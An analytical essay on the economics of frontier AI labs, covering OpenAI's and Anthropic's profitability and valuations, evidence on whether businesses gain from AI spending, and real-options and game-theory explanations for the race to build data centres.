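Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) tested the claim in *Can AI companies become profitable?* by estimating what OpenAI earned while GPT-5 was its main model, from August to December 2025. They had to include OpenAI's other products because the company's finances do not separate them. They put revenue at about $6 billion and the cost of compute to serve users at about $4 billion, leaving a gross profit of about $2 billion. Staff, marketing and administration costs used up almost all of that.

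OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before it launched GPT-5. At $500 million of gross profit a month, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to recover that spending, even without counting staff and marketing costs. OpenAI replaced it after four months, when it was still about $3 billion short. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months.

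The $5 billion figure is debatable. It leaves out work from before April 2025, some of which GPT-5 relied on, but includes research that may help later models. OpenAI's gross margin also depends on how the cost of free users is classified. They accounted for nearly half the cost of serving users in 2025. If that counted as marketing, the gross margin for the year would have been about 66 percent instead of about 33 percent.

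Anthropic's 2026 results give Altman and Amodei more support. In the second and third quarters, it took in $28.5 billion and spent $15.5 billion on compute, leaving $13 billion. It spent about $6.3 billion on compute for all purposes in the two quarters before that. Even if salaries and other development costs doubled that amount, the $13 billion would have covered it. This test is cautious because it counts all the later compute as a cost of serving customers, although some went to developing new models. But like the GPT-5 estimate of gross profit, it leaves out the cost of staff who serve customers.

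Anthropic's much-quoted gross margin of 85 percent, which Palazzolo discusses in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, is weaker support for the claim. According to Peterson, a similar margin reported in September left out both the cost of model training and the cloud companies' share of sales. A margin like this shows that serving customers is profitable, which is only part of the claim.

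OpenAI has published nothing that would allow the same test for GPT-6. Its compute spending averages about $12.5 billion a quarter in 2026, more than its third-quarter revenue. Either its models don't earn back what they cost or their successors cost far more, and the available figures don't show which.

Even if every model pays for itself, a lab could not become safely profitable by skipping the next one. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. A lab that stopped developing new models while its rivals continued would probably lose much of its revenue within a year. Revenue might hold up if every lab stopped, since You and Bye expect it to keep growing for a while even without better models, as more people adopt the existing ones. A lab short of money therefore has good reason to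 cut almost anything else before its next model, unless it expects rivals to slow down too.

### What the valuations would require

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic at $965 billion in May. Peterson calculates the revenue each lab would need in ten years to justify those valuations. The method adds up all the cash the company will produce, counting later cash for less because investors could have earned a return elsewhere in the meantime. A dollar received in ten years is worth about 25 cents today if investors require a return of 15 percent a year, and about 39 cents if they require 10 percent.

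The equation, written here for a ten-year period, is:

λP = Σ [R₀ × (R₁₀ ÷ R₀)^(t/10) × mₜ ÷ (1 + r)^t] + q × R₁₀ × m₁₀ × (1 + g) ÷ [(r − g) × (1 + r)^10]

The sum gives today's value of the cash from years t = 1 to 10, and the last term gives today's value of all the cash after that.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the main case |
|---|---|---|
| P | Price of the whole company | $852 billion for OpenAI, $965 billion for Anthropic |
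| λ | Share of the price that the business must justify | 1 (all of it) |
| R₀ | Annualized revenue at the start | $24 billion for OpenAI, $47 billion for Anthropic |
| R₁₀ | Revenue in year ten | The number to find |
| mₜ | Share of revenue left as free cash flow in year t | Rises evenly from −10% to 25% |
| r | Discount rate, or required yearly return | 15% |
| g | Yearly growth after year ten | 2% |
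| q | Weight given to cash after year ten | 1 (full weight) |

Peterson observes only the prices and starting revenues and assumes the other inputs, including that revenue grows by the same percentage every year. The equation therefore has one unknown, R₁₀.

| Case | OpenAI's revenue in year ten | Anthropic's revenue in year ten |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | $1.32 trillion | $1.47 trillion |
| Discount rate of 10% | $571 billion | $638 billion |
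| Final cash margin of 40% | $797 billion | $879 billion |
| Both of these changes | $347 billion | $386 billion |
| No positive cash flow until year seven | $1.44 trillion | $1.63 trillion |
| Cash after year ten counts for half | $2.17 trillion | $2.39 trillion |

In the main case, OpenAI's revenue must grow 49 percent a year for ten years and Anthropic's 41 percent. With the lower discount rate and higher margin, the required growth falls to 31 percent a year for OpenAI and 23 percent for Anthropic.

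The 40 percent margin is generous. Peterson calculates a comparable figure of 34.5 percent for ServiceNow, an established subscription software company, and 15.6 percent for the consulting firm Accenture. ServiceNow's figure falls to 19.7 percent if the shares it gives employees count as a cost. The 25 percent margin is therefore easier to defend. At that margin and a 10 percent discount rate, the two labs' valuations still require about $1.2 trillion a year in combined revenue.

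About three quarters of each lab's value in the main case comes from cash it would produce after year ten. OpenAI's free cash flow in year ten would be about $330 billion. If that grew 2 percent a year forever, the cash produced after year ten would be worth about $2.6 trillion in year ten ($330 billion × 1.02 ÷ 0.13). Discounting it back ten years gives $640 billion, or 75 percent of the $852 billion price. The first ten years contribute less because margins start below zero and revenue is small until near the end. OpenAI would produce a total of only $14.6 billion of free cash in the first five years.

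A lower discount rate puts even more of the value in the distant future. At 10 percent, with the higher margin, about 80 percent of OpenAI's value comes after year ten. The price therefore depends mostly on whether a lab can stay highly profitable through the late 2030s and beyond, although its models now go out of date within months.

Peterson's main case has OpenAI's revenue reaching about $36 billion and Anthropic's about $66 billion after one year, and both labs have already passed those levels. But OpenAI is losing far more cash than the main case assumes. It expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, compared with a loss of about $2 billion in the main case's first year. When Peterson included the reported five-year deficit of $278 billion, the revenue OpenAI needs in year ten rose about 24 percent, to $1.63 trillion. The required revenue depends more on how long the later profits last than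 on early losses, even ones this large.

Valuations have also risen since. Anthropic's shares are 45 percent above their November offering price, which values the company at roughly $2.2 trillion. Peterson finds that a $2 trillion valuation requires $3.1 trillion of revenue in year ten in the main case, or $820 billion with the lower discount rate and higher margin. OpenAI has been seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which would raise the year-ten revenue it needs in the main case to nearly $2 trillion.

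PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation requires $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030, with gross margins of 40 to 50 percent. Peterson's main case has Anthropic's revenue reaching only about $190 billion after four years, so much more of the growth must come later. PitchBook's estimate can be checked sooner because Peterson's depends on profits in the late 2030s.

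### What investors may believe

Peterson's calculation shows what would have to happen to justify the prices, but not whether investors expect it to happen. The $852 billion price is consistent with revenue of $347 billion or $1.32 trillion, depending on the return investors require and the profit margin they assume, neither of which they have disclosed. Some investors may also expect income from sources other than selling access to models, or hope to sell their shares to someone more optimistic before year ten.

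A lab's headline valuation may also differ from what investors think the business is worth. New investors often get preferred shares with protections that ordinary shares lack, so multiplying the price they pay per share by the total number of shares can overstate the company's value. Some investors sell compute to the labs and may profit from those sales even if their shares lose value.

A high valuation is therefore poor evidence that investors are betting on AGI. According to the same Financial Times report, OpenAI projects $350 billion of revenue in 2030, which would already slightly exceed what the March price requires in year ten under the most favourable assumptions. An investor who demands a 15 percent return and expects ordinary margins would need to expect much higher revenue.

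The revenue to justify these valuations would have to come from customers. Peterson supposes that people and businesses spend $5 trillion a year on AI software and services in 2036. At the March and May valuations, OpenAI and Anthropic would together need 56 percent of that spending in the main case, or 15 percent with the lower discount rate and higher margin. If total spending were $2 trillion, the main case would be impossible because the two labs would need more than the entire amount.

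Subscriptions could supply only a small part of the revenue OpenAI's valuation would require. Peterson estimates that 200 million consumer subscriptions and 100 million business seats would bring in about $53 billion a year. Those numbers are achievable, since ChatGPT passed 100 million paying users in December 2026. But if OpenAI sold only access to its models, customers who pay by usage would have to provide another $295 billion a year even under the most favourable assumptions, and about $1.27 trillion in the main case.

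## Do the businesses that buy AI earn a return on it?

Customers will spend that much on AI only if it is worth more to them than it costs. People often confuse four signs of success: adoption, time saved on tasks, profit for the buyer and revenue for the seller. Each can occur without the next.

Suppose a company spends $10 million a year on 50 programmers and $300,000 on AI tools that save them 10 percent of their time. If the programmers use that time for work the company would otherwise have paid for, it saves $1 million and comes out $700,000 ahead. If competition then halves the price of the tools, the company comes out $850,000 ahead, but the seller loses half its revenue from that customer, which widens the gap between AI revenue and capital spending.

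If the programmers instead spend the saved time on features that no customer wants, the company is $300,000 worse off, but the seller earns as much as before, at least until the company reviews its budget. If every company in an industry saves money and cuts its prices to match its rivals, the gain goes to their customers.

Consumers are the clearest case of buyers gaining while sellers earn little. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), generative AI was worth $172 billion a year more to Americans than they paid for it, up from $112 billion a year earlier, and most of the tools were free or nearly free.

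AI labs usually charge businesses by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. According to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026), Ara Kharazian, the lead economist at the payments company Ramp, argues that this pricing rewards Anthropic for steering customers to expensive models when cheaper ones would do.

### How many businesses use AI?

Published adoption rates range from 11 to 88 percent, mainly because they measure different things. The highest comes from surveys in the Stanford report. Ramp counts how many of its business customers pay for AI, and *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) gives the latest figure. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers large listed American companies and also cites the Census Bureau's survey of businesses of all sizes.

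| What the figure measures | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Surveyed organizations that use AI | 2025 | 88% |
| Ramp customers that pay for AI | October 2026 | 56.8% |
| S&P 500 companies that use AI in production or have integrated it deeply | 2025 | 21% |
| American businesses that used AI for any function in the past two weeks | April 2026 | 19.8% |
| S&P 500 companies that have integrated AI deeply | 2025 | 11% |

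Ramp counts a business with one ChatGPT subscription as an adopter, just like one that runs its whole call centre on AI. The Census figure has nearly doubled from 10 percent in October 2025, but the bureau has since changed its question from whether businesses use AI to produce goods and services to whether they use it in any business function. It is therefore unclear how much of the increase reflects growth in adoption.

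Yu and colleagues tried to separate serious use from publicity. They collected passages about AI from companies' annual filings to the US securities regulator, since the law forbids materially misleading statements in those filings. A language model scored each company from 1 (no current use) to 5 (AI embedded throughout the business). Their data cover 510 companies from 2016 to 2025. The share scoring 4 or 5 more than quadrupled from 5 percent in 2022, but two-thirds of those companies were in the technology sector.

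### What do buyers gain?

The most famous estimate is now mostly of historical interest. *The GenAI Divide*, published by MIT's NANDA project in July 2025, reported that 95 percent of organizations were getting no return on generative AI. It drew on a review of about 300 public AI projects, interviews at 52 organizations and a survey of 153 senior leaders. The figure referred to AI tools built for particular tasks. About 60 percent of organizations had looked into such tools, 20 percent had run a trial and 5 percent had put one into use with a measurable effect.

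Critics pointed out that most of the 95 percent had therefore never tried one, and that a quarter of the organizations that ran a trial had succeeded. The count also left out general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which about 40 percent of organizations had deployed. NANDA also had an interest in the result, because it was developing infrastructure for AI agents, which the report presented as the solution.

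Studies of individual tasks were already more encouraging. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an AI assistant helped about 5,000 customer-support workers resolve 14 percent more issues per hour. But Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots saved users in 11 Danish occupations only about 3 percent of their time and had no measurable effect on their pay or hours. These studies used models that are now far out of date, so their results are a poor guide to how much time AI saves today. The Danish result still suggests that saving workers time may not change anything their employer records.

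Many managers remain disappointed in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that "the value didn't arrive" after they invested in AI. Two-fifths of the companies reported disappointing cost savings. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* recounts that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, and that its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said he found it hard to connect the spending to anything customers value. ("Tokenmaxxing" is slang for using as many tokens as possible.) OpenAI's Sam Altman called corporate concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far."

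The results are more mixed in the accounts of large companies. Yu and colleagues found that technology companies with no AI use had an average net profit margin of 14.4 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for those that had put AI into particular products or processes and 17.4 percent for those that had integrated it deeply. Economists call this pattern a J-curve, in which a company first pays to reorganize its work around a new technology and profits later.

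This evidence is weaker than it looks because the top score, 5, goes to companies whose filings describe AI as central to their financial performance, so a company that already profits from AI is more likely to get it. Many of these companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, also sell AI. All of the "Magnificent Seven" technology giants except Apple have scored 5 since 2023. Nvidia's profit margin reflects how well it sells chips and doesn't measure whether its customers benefit from them. The averages also compare different companies, so they don't show that any one company's profits fell and then recovered.

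Yu and colleagues found no link between AI adoption and revenue per employee, their measure of productivity. Their sample had only 19 deep adopters outside technology, too few for a useful comparison of profits. In October 2026, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo wrote in *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* that AI had brought "zero financial payoff" to corporate America outside technology. Companies early in their adoption may not yet see gains in their accounts, so this is better evidence about AI's current returns than about its eventual value.

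Ramp's data are more favourable to AI. The quarter of its customers that spend most on AI more than doubled their revenue between November 2022 and December 2025, according to Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026). Revenue at customers that bought no AI grew only 15 percent. The two groups had grown at similar rates before ChatGPT appeared, which makes it less likely that the heavy spenders were already better companies.

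But AI may not have caused the difference. A startup that raises money from investors can spend it on both AI and expansion, and an app maker that resells AI models has to buy more AI as its sales grow. The same problem affects *Does AI eliminate jobs?* (Kharazian, 2026), a study of more than 21,000 American firms by Ramp and the workforce-data company Revelio Labs. It reports that firms that adopted AI increased employment by 10 percent. If AI caused some of this growth, surveys about cost savings would miss part of its value, because these firms used it to expand rather than to cut payroll.

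### Where the 80 percent figure comes from

Many articles say that 1 percent of companies account for 80 percent of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers* traces the claim to Kharazian's social media posts, and he repeats it in his November letter. The claim is based on card and bill payments by Ramp's customers, which SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) puts at more than 85,000 American businesses. One percent of them is about 850 businesses, or roughly 480 if Kharazian counts only those that pay for AI.

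The figure therefore describes Ramp's customers, who may differ from the labs' customers as a whole. Yu and colleagues note that Ramp's data lean toward smaller companies and include few of the S&P 500. Ramp may also miss purchases made through cloud marketplaces, because those payments go to the cloud company. Such purchases made up nearly half of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. The 80 percent figure also excludes consumer subscriptions, so it does not apply to OpenAI's total revenue.

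Other evidence does suggest that revenue is heavily concentrated among a few customers. PYMNTS reports that Cursor and another programming tool, GitHub Copilot, supplied about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's revenue when it reached $5 billion in 2025. That share is close to the 24 percent that Anthropic's prospectus attributes to its two largest customers. PYMNTS also equates the concentration that Ramp found with an estimate that about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage-priced sales. The two are different, because a lab could sell by usage to a million customers of equal size.

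Cursor and Copilot also serve many programmers, so the models have more end users than direct customers. But a lab would suffer if one of these companies switched to a rival's model. According to Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, most heavy users already buy from several AI suppliers, so switching should be fairly easy for them.

Spending per employee is at least as uneven. In October 2026, the median firm in Ramp's top 1 percent spent $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median firm overall spent $16.32. The gap comes partly from what Ramp counts as AI spending. TechInformed reports that Ramp includes payments for rented AI chips, so some of the heaviest spenders may be AI companies buying computing power for the products they sell.

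### Are customers cutting back?

Some companies encouraged employees to use as much AI as possible in the spring, but by summer many were trying to control the cost. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon and Meta scrapped leaderboards of token use in May, and that Microsoft cancelled subscriptions to Anthropic's programming tool. Other firms made a cheaper model the default for employees.

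The average price that businesses on Ramp paid per million tokens fell 41 percent, from $1.15 in March to 68 cents by early September, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. Customers were moving to mid-priced models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet, and the labs were cutting prices. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent. Few customers switched to open-source or Chinese models, which at most 3.6 percent of businesses on Ramp used.

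Anthropic's Fable 5 was the most capable model available when it came out, but in its first month it made up only 6 percent of the Anthropic tokens that businesses bought. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* calls the model's price, about $10 per million tokens, a new upper limit on what businesses will pay. One month of data is too little to establish that. In October, the labs' best models accounted for 69.5 percent of businesses' spending on models, slightly more than in September, so businesses still buy expensive models for some work.

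The heaviest spenders' cutbacks also look less serious than they did at first. Ramp originally reported that monthly spending per employee in the top 1 percent fell 9.7 percent in August, from $7,976 to $7,205. It warned that many engineers take holidays in August and that it had just raised its July figure from about $7,400. Its October figure was $10,200, up 9 percent from September, which implies a September figure of about $9,400. Either these firms raised their spending by almost a third in one month, or Ramp has revised the earlier figures again. Either way, August's fall is poor evidence of a lasting decline.

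The slow growth in total spending is more worrying for the labs. AI spending by Ramp's customers reached a record in October, but it was only 1.65 percent higher than in September. At that rate, spending would grow about 22 percent in a year, while Bernstein and Cummings think AI revenue must at least triple next year. Spending on OpenAI's tokens rose 2.1 percent, and spending on Anthropic's rose 0.5 percent.

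Customers were using more AI for nearly the same money. The average price per token fell 21 percent over roughly the same month, so the number of tokens they bought must have risen by about 28 percent (1.01 ÷ 0.79). The invented company was in a similar position after its tools halved in price.

### Why is compute still sold out?

The companies that rent out chips report strong demand. In November 2026, CoreWeave's chief executive said the company was "largely sold out through 2027" (Thoelcke, 2026, *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*). CoreWeave's prices for two older generations of Nvidia chips rose 30 to 50 percent in a quarter. Oracle had 97.9 percent of its AI chips in use and renewed expiring contracts at prices 20 percent higher.

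These prices are stronger evidence of a shortage than the companies' descriptions of their waiting lists. The television presenter Jim Cramer said CoreWeave's chief executive had told him that customers wanted ten times the capacity the company could offer for 2027. But adding up such requests exaggerates demand, because a customer that needs one cluster may ask several suppliers for it.

Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated in June that the number of tokens the world's computers can serve was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) presents this as an informal estimate and warns that supply and demand are hard to compare. The estimated rates work out to monthly growth of 10 to 12 percent in supply and about 21 percent in demand. The 28 percent rise among Ramp's customers in October is consistent with a widening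 shortage.

Chips can become more expensive while tokens become cheaper because better software and smaller models let the same chip produce more tokens. Labs can also accept lower margins to win customers from each other.

If a lab's chips cost 40 percent more to rent and its tokens sell for 41 percent less, each chip must produce roughly 2.4 times as many tokens (1.4 ÷ 0.59) for the lab to keep the same margin. Labs with long contracts at older prices have more time to adjust than labs that rent at short notice.

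The shortage is good evidence that the machines are in use, but weaker evidence that the businesses buying AI earn a return. Labs also use chips to develop new models, and can pay for this with investors' money. OpenAI spent more than twice its revenue in the third quarter, so it does not recover its full costs from customers.

Demand from businesses may also depend on how much AI work their employees can supervise. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Kharazian (2026) found that Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8 percent in late 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of ordinary card payments. AI agents working around the clock would push that share toward 14 percent. Use of such agents could still be growing if employees' weekday use is growing faster. But most business use still seems to follow the working week, which limits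 how fast it can grow unless companies trust AI with more unsupervised work.

### Are returns weak, delayed or concentrated?

If businesses earned weak returns on AI, they would eventually stop paying for it, and much of the new capacity would have no lasting market. Weak returns are hard to reconcile with the behaviour of engineering teams, which account for 72 percent of the business AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department. These teams have seen the bills and started to economize, but they use more AI than ever. Their spending has fallen from its summer peak, though falling prices could explain that.

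It is not yet clear whether returns outside technology are weak or only delayed. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric power, so a few disappointing years would not be unusual. In an early sign that use is spreading, customer support's share of the spending that Ramp classifies rose from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October. However, much of this work can run on cheap models that earn the labs less.

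If returns are only delayed, the investment may be sound for owners who can afford to wait, such as Alphabet. Among firms on Ramp, the median firm's monthly AI spending rose from $11.95 per employee in July to $16.32 in October. At that pace, it would reach $801, the level of today's top 10 percent, in about three years. At October's slower pace of 6 percent a month, it would take about five and a half years.

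The present evidence best fits the view that returns on AI are concentrated among a few kinds of buyers. AI seems valuable enough to technology companies and programmers that they keep using more of it, while most other businesses spend very little on it and have earned little profit from it. Concentrated spending can support fast growth, because a lab needs to persuade only a few customers to spend more, but it also makes revenue fragile. If 1 percent of customers supply 80 percent of a lab's business revenue and cut their spending by a quarter, the lab loses 20 percent of that revenue, and the other customers together would have to double their spending to replace it.

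Kharazian describes the top 1 percent as largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Many of them therefore pay for AI partly with investors' money, and the labs also rely on investors for part of their spending. If investors became more cautious, the labs could lose funding and customers at the same time.

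## Why do companies keep spending when the returns are uncertain?

A company that doubts whether its AI customers will keep paying could wait a year before building its next data centre. Economists have a standard argument that a company often should wait, even when a project already looks profitable, if it can postpone the investment but cannot get its money back afterward.

Money spent on data centres is hard to recover, which gives companies a reason to wait when returns are uncertain. Pindyck (1990) notes in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that even new computers resell for well below what they cost. AI chips also improve every year, so a company without rivals would have a second reason to wait. Yet the large technology companies have raised their spending sharply every year since 2023.

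### The value of waiting

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the argument at length in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. Pindyck's earlier paper illustrates it with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year, forever, at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10 percent.

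If the company builds now, it can expect sales worth $1,100 in today's money, for a profit of $300. If it waits a year, it can choose to build only if the price rises. The factory would then be worth $1,650, for a profit of $850. Half of that, discounted by one year, is $386. Waiting is therefore worth $86 more than building now, even though the company gives up the first year's sale. The gain comes from avoiding the bad outcome, in which the company would have paid $800 for a factory worth $550.

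If the factory cost less than $642, the company should build at once, because the sale lost by waiting would outweigh the benefit of knowing the price.

In a more general version, the value of the project drifts up and down continuously. Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, derives the rule for a company with no rivals. It should invest only when the project's value V reaches a certain multiple of its cost K:

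V ≥ K × β ÷ (β − 1), where β = ½ × [1 − 2μ/σ² + √((1 − 2μ/σ²)² + 8r/σ²)]

Here r is the interest rate, μ is the project's expected annual growth in value, and σ is its volatility, or how much its value typically varies in a year. With an interest rate of 10 percent and no expected growth, the multiple rises quickly with volatility.

| Volatility per year | Value the project must reach, per $100 of cost |
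|---|---|
| 20% | $156 |
| 30% | $193 |
| 40% | $238 |
| 60% | $352 |

Simulations in McDonald and Siegel's *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) similarly showed that a company might reasonably wait until a project was worth twice its cost. AI revenue is at least as hard to predict as the value of most projects, so a company acting alone should demand a large margin of safety.

### How rivals change the calculation

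Pindyck allows that a company may be unable to wait if a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one. In the widget example, suppose there is some chance that a rival will take the whole market during the year. Waiting is then worth $386 multiplied by the chance that the rival doesn't take it. If the rival has more than about a 22 percent chance of taking the market, the company should build now.

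A company may invest early because a rival might otherwise get there first. Economists call this preemption. In Weeds's extreme case, two identical companies compete for a prize that goes entirely to whichever invests first. Each wants to move just before the other, so they invest as soon as the project is worth slightly more than it costs. At 30 percent volatility, a company with no rival would wait until the project was worth $193 for every $100 of cost, while two rivals would invest at just over $100.

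*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) proves that when moving first is more profitable than moving second, two competing companies will keep moving earlier until the leader earns no more than the follower. The paper also shows that this does not hold in general for more than two companies, so it applies only loosely to AI. Still, it suggests that the revenue gap may partly be a result of the race. Returns could be weak because companies built too early, even if the technology is very valuable.

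Companies with rivals sometimes delay investing. Fudenberg and Tirole find that two rivals may both adopt a technology late if the gain from going first is small enough. In Weeds's fuller model, investing only starts a research project that may fail, so the second company to invest can still win. Sometimes one company invests early and the other follows. In other cases, both wait longer than a company with no rival would, because each fears starting a race. Weeds compares them to distance runners who stay in a pack until somebody sprints. This restraint is much harder to maintain once a race has started, as it clearly has in AI.

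The incentive to keep spending also depends on whether a company that falls behind can catch up. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues argue in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that even a tiny head start can drive out rivals under some conditions, depending partly on whether a follower can leapfrog the leader. Leads in AI models have been short, as GPT-5's was, which gives lagging labs a reason to keep spending. A lead in computing capacity may last longer because power and construction take time to arrange.

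Companies may also overbuild to discourage competitors. *Strategic capacity investment under uncertainty* (Huisman and Kort, 2015) finds that a company trying to deter a competitor overinvests in capacity, which makes the competitor build later and build less. Greater uncertainty makes this strategy more likely, whereas in the widget example uncertainty is the reason to wait. Doubts about future AI revenue could therefore raise or lower spending.

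### A game with two companies

A simple game shows how two companies can end up spending more than either would like. Each must decide whether to build a large data centre without knowing the other's choice. The numbers are invented profits and losses, in billions of dollars.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 40, B gets 40 | A loses 80, B gets 100 |
| **A builds** | A gets 100, B loses 80 | A loses 50, B loses 50 |

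Suppose two AI companies, A and B, face the same payoffs and must each choose whether to build or hold back. If B holds back, A gets 100 by building and 40 by holding back. If B builds, A loses 50 by building and 80 by holding back. A does better by building in both cases, and so does B. They both build and each lose 50, although each would have made 40 if both had held back.

Now suppose that lenders and shareholders demand higher returns, which adds 40 to the cost of building.

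| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 40, B gets 40 | A loses 80, B gets 60 |
| **A builds** | A gets 60, B loses 80 | A loses 90, B loses 90 |

If its rival holds back, a company still prefers to build, because it gains 60 rather than 40. But if its rival builds, the company now prefers to hold back, because it loses 80 rather than 90. The stable outcome is for one company to build and the other to stay out. More expensive finance has therefore reduced the number of companies building from two to one, and their combined loss from 100 to 20, even though building costs more.

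Whether the companies build depends on the size of the extra cost. If it is below 30, both still build but lose more. If it is between 30 and 60, only one builds, and above 60, neither does. A rise in borrowing costs might therefore have no visible effect on a race until it passes some threshold.

Nothing in the second game determines which company builds, so both could still build or both could stay out. If they choose at the same time and neither can predict the other, the stable pattern is for each to build with a probability of two-thirds, which means both build 44 percent of the time. But if only B faces the higher cost, A builds whatever B does, and B stays out.

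The result also depends heavily on the loss from being left behind. If that loss were 40 instead of 80, only one company would build, even at the original cost. The case for a race in AI therefore depends as much on the losses companies fear as on the gains they hope for. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a race in which a failure would harm every competitor.

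Real companies also choose how much to build. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race* (Kuhle, 2026) considers a company whose returns rise exponentially with the skill of its AI model, so that each improvement is worth more than the last. Under many versions of this assumption, the company spends as much as it can borrow. Kuhle cites Google, which had $165 billion of cash flow in 2025 and planned to spend $185 billion in 2026. If Kuhle is right, even a small reduction in available finance would slow the race immediately. But the falling prices of older AI models give some reason to doubt that returns rise exponentially.

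### What executives say about investing too little

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, clearly expressed the fear of falling behind when a Barclays analyst asked him on July 23, 2024, whether the cloud industry might be overbuilt by the following year. According to the transcript of Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), he answered that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting." He added that failing to invest enough to be at the front would have much more significant downsides.

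This is close to the reasoning in the game, where a company loses more by holding back alone than by building too much. Pichai also gave a reason unrelated to rivals, saying that if Google built too much, it could use the surplus elsewhere in its business. That makes Google's investment only partly irreversible, which weakens the case for waiting. A neocloud lacks this option because it has no search engine or video service to run on its spare machines.

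Meta's Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged in September 2025 that an AI bubble was possible, according to Dubach. Meta spent $72 billion that year and expects to spend about twice as much in 2026. This is consistent with Meta seeing building too much as less dangerous than building too little, though Zuckerberg may have thought a bubble was unlikely.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei sounded more like Pindyck. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, he imagined buying enough compute for $1 trillion of revenue and earning only $800 billion. According to Dubach, he said "there's no hedge on Earth that could stop me from going bankrupt" in that case. A lab with no other large business cannot absorb a mistake as Google can, so it has more to gain from waiting. Anthropic has still committed to buying enormous amounts of compute. Fear of rivals could explain this, or its rapid revenue growth could.

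Alphabet's more recent explanations put less weight on competitors. On October 12, 2026, its president, Ruth Porat, said the company was short of capacity and would increase its spending significantly in 2027. "By the time you need it, it's too late," she said of investing for growth, as Lake (2026) reports in *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*. This remark is poor evidence of a race, because a monopolist with long construction times could say the same thing.

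In the same interview, Porat responded to Chris Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, who expects the boom to destroy a great deal of American capital. Wood argues that cheap Chinese models will turn AI into a commodity. Shontell (2026), in *Alphabet's chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning*, adds that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, gets 70 percent of its usage from outside China. Porat called it illogical to say that a company with more demand than it can serve will fail to earn a return.

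Her reply is inadequate because strong demand shows that customers want compute at today's price, but that price may not cover the full cost of the equipment over its life. Wood's argument also has a weakness, since few of the American businesses in Ramp's data have switched to Chinese models. If he is right, though, the lone builder's prize in the game would be much smaller than the companies believe.

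All of these executives have an interest in reassuring investors, so their statements are better evidence of how they justify spending than of why they spend.

### Growth, unserved customers and existing businesses

Even if companies weren't worried about each other, they might spend this much because they expect AI to become far more valuable, have customers they cannot serve, or want to protect a business they already own.

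Google's cloud business is good evidence that some customers are unserved. Lake reports that Google's cloud revenue rose 82 percent in a year, to $24.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and that the business's operating profit more than tripled to $8.8 billion. That growth adds about $45 billion in revenue a year, or about 49 cents for each dollar of Alphabet's total capital spending in 2025, which was $91.4 billion.

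That passes a rough test based on the earlier calculation, in which the four large companies needed about 41 cents of yearly revenue for each dollar of spending. The comparison is imperfect because some of the new revenue is unrelated to AI and some of the spending supports Google's other products. It also covers only past spending. Alphabet plans to spend about $200 billion in 2026, which would require another $82 billion of yearly revenue by the same standard.

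Demand from cloud customers explains much less of the spending at Meta, which makes most of its money from advertising. Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, reports that Meta's capital spending nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Better AI may help Meta sell more advertising, but that is a different reason to invest from having customers already waiting for computing capacity.

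Protecting an existing business can justify spending that produces no new revenue. Suppose a company owns a search engine worth $2 trillion and believes spending $150 billion on AI will cut its chance of losing that business from 20 percent to 10 percent. The lower risk is worth an expected $200 billion, so the spending is worthwhile even if the AI products earn nothing. An analyst measuring the revenue gap would still count the whole $150 billion as unrecovered.

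AI has shown little sign so far of damaging Google's main business. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) said revenue from Search and related products had grown 17 percent in a year. Either Google's defence is working or the threat was smaller than it feared. A company spending to defend its business needs only to keep up with its rivals, so it should be more willing to slow down when they do than a company trying to win the whole market.

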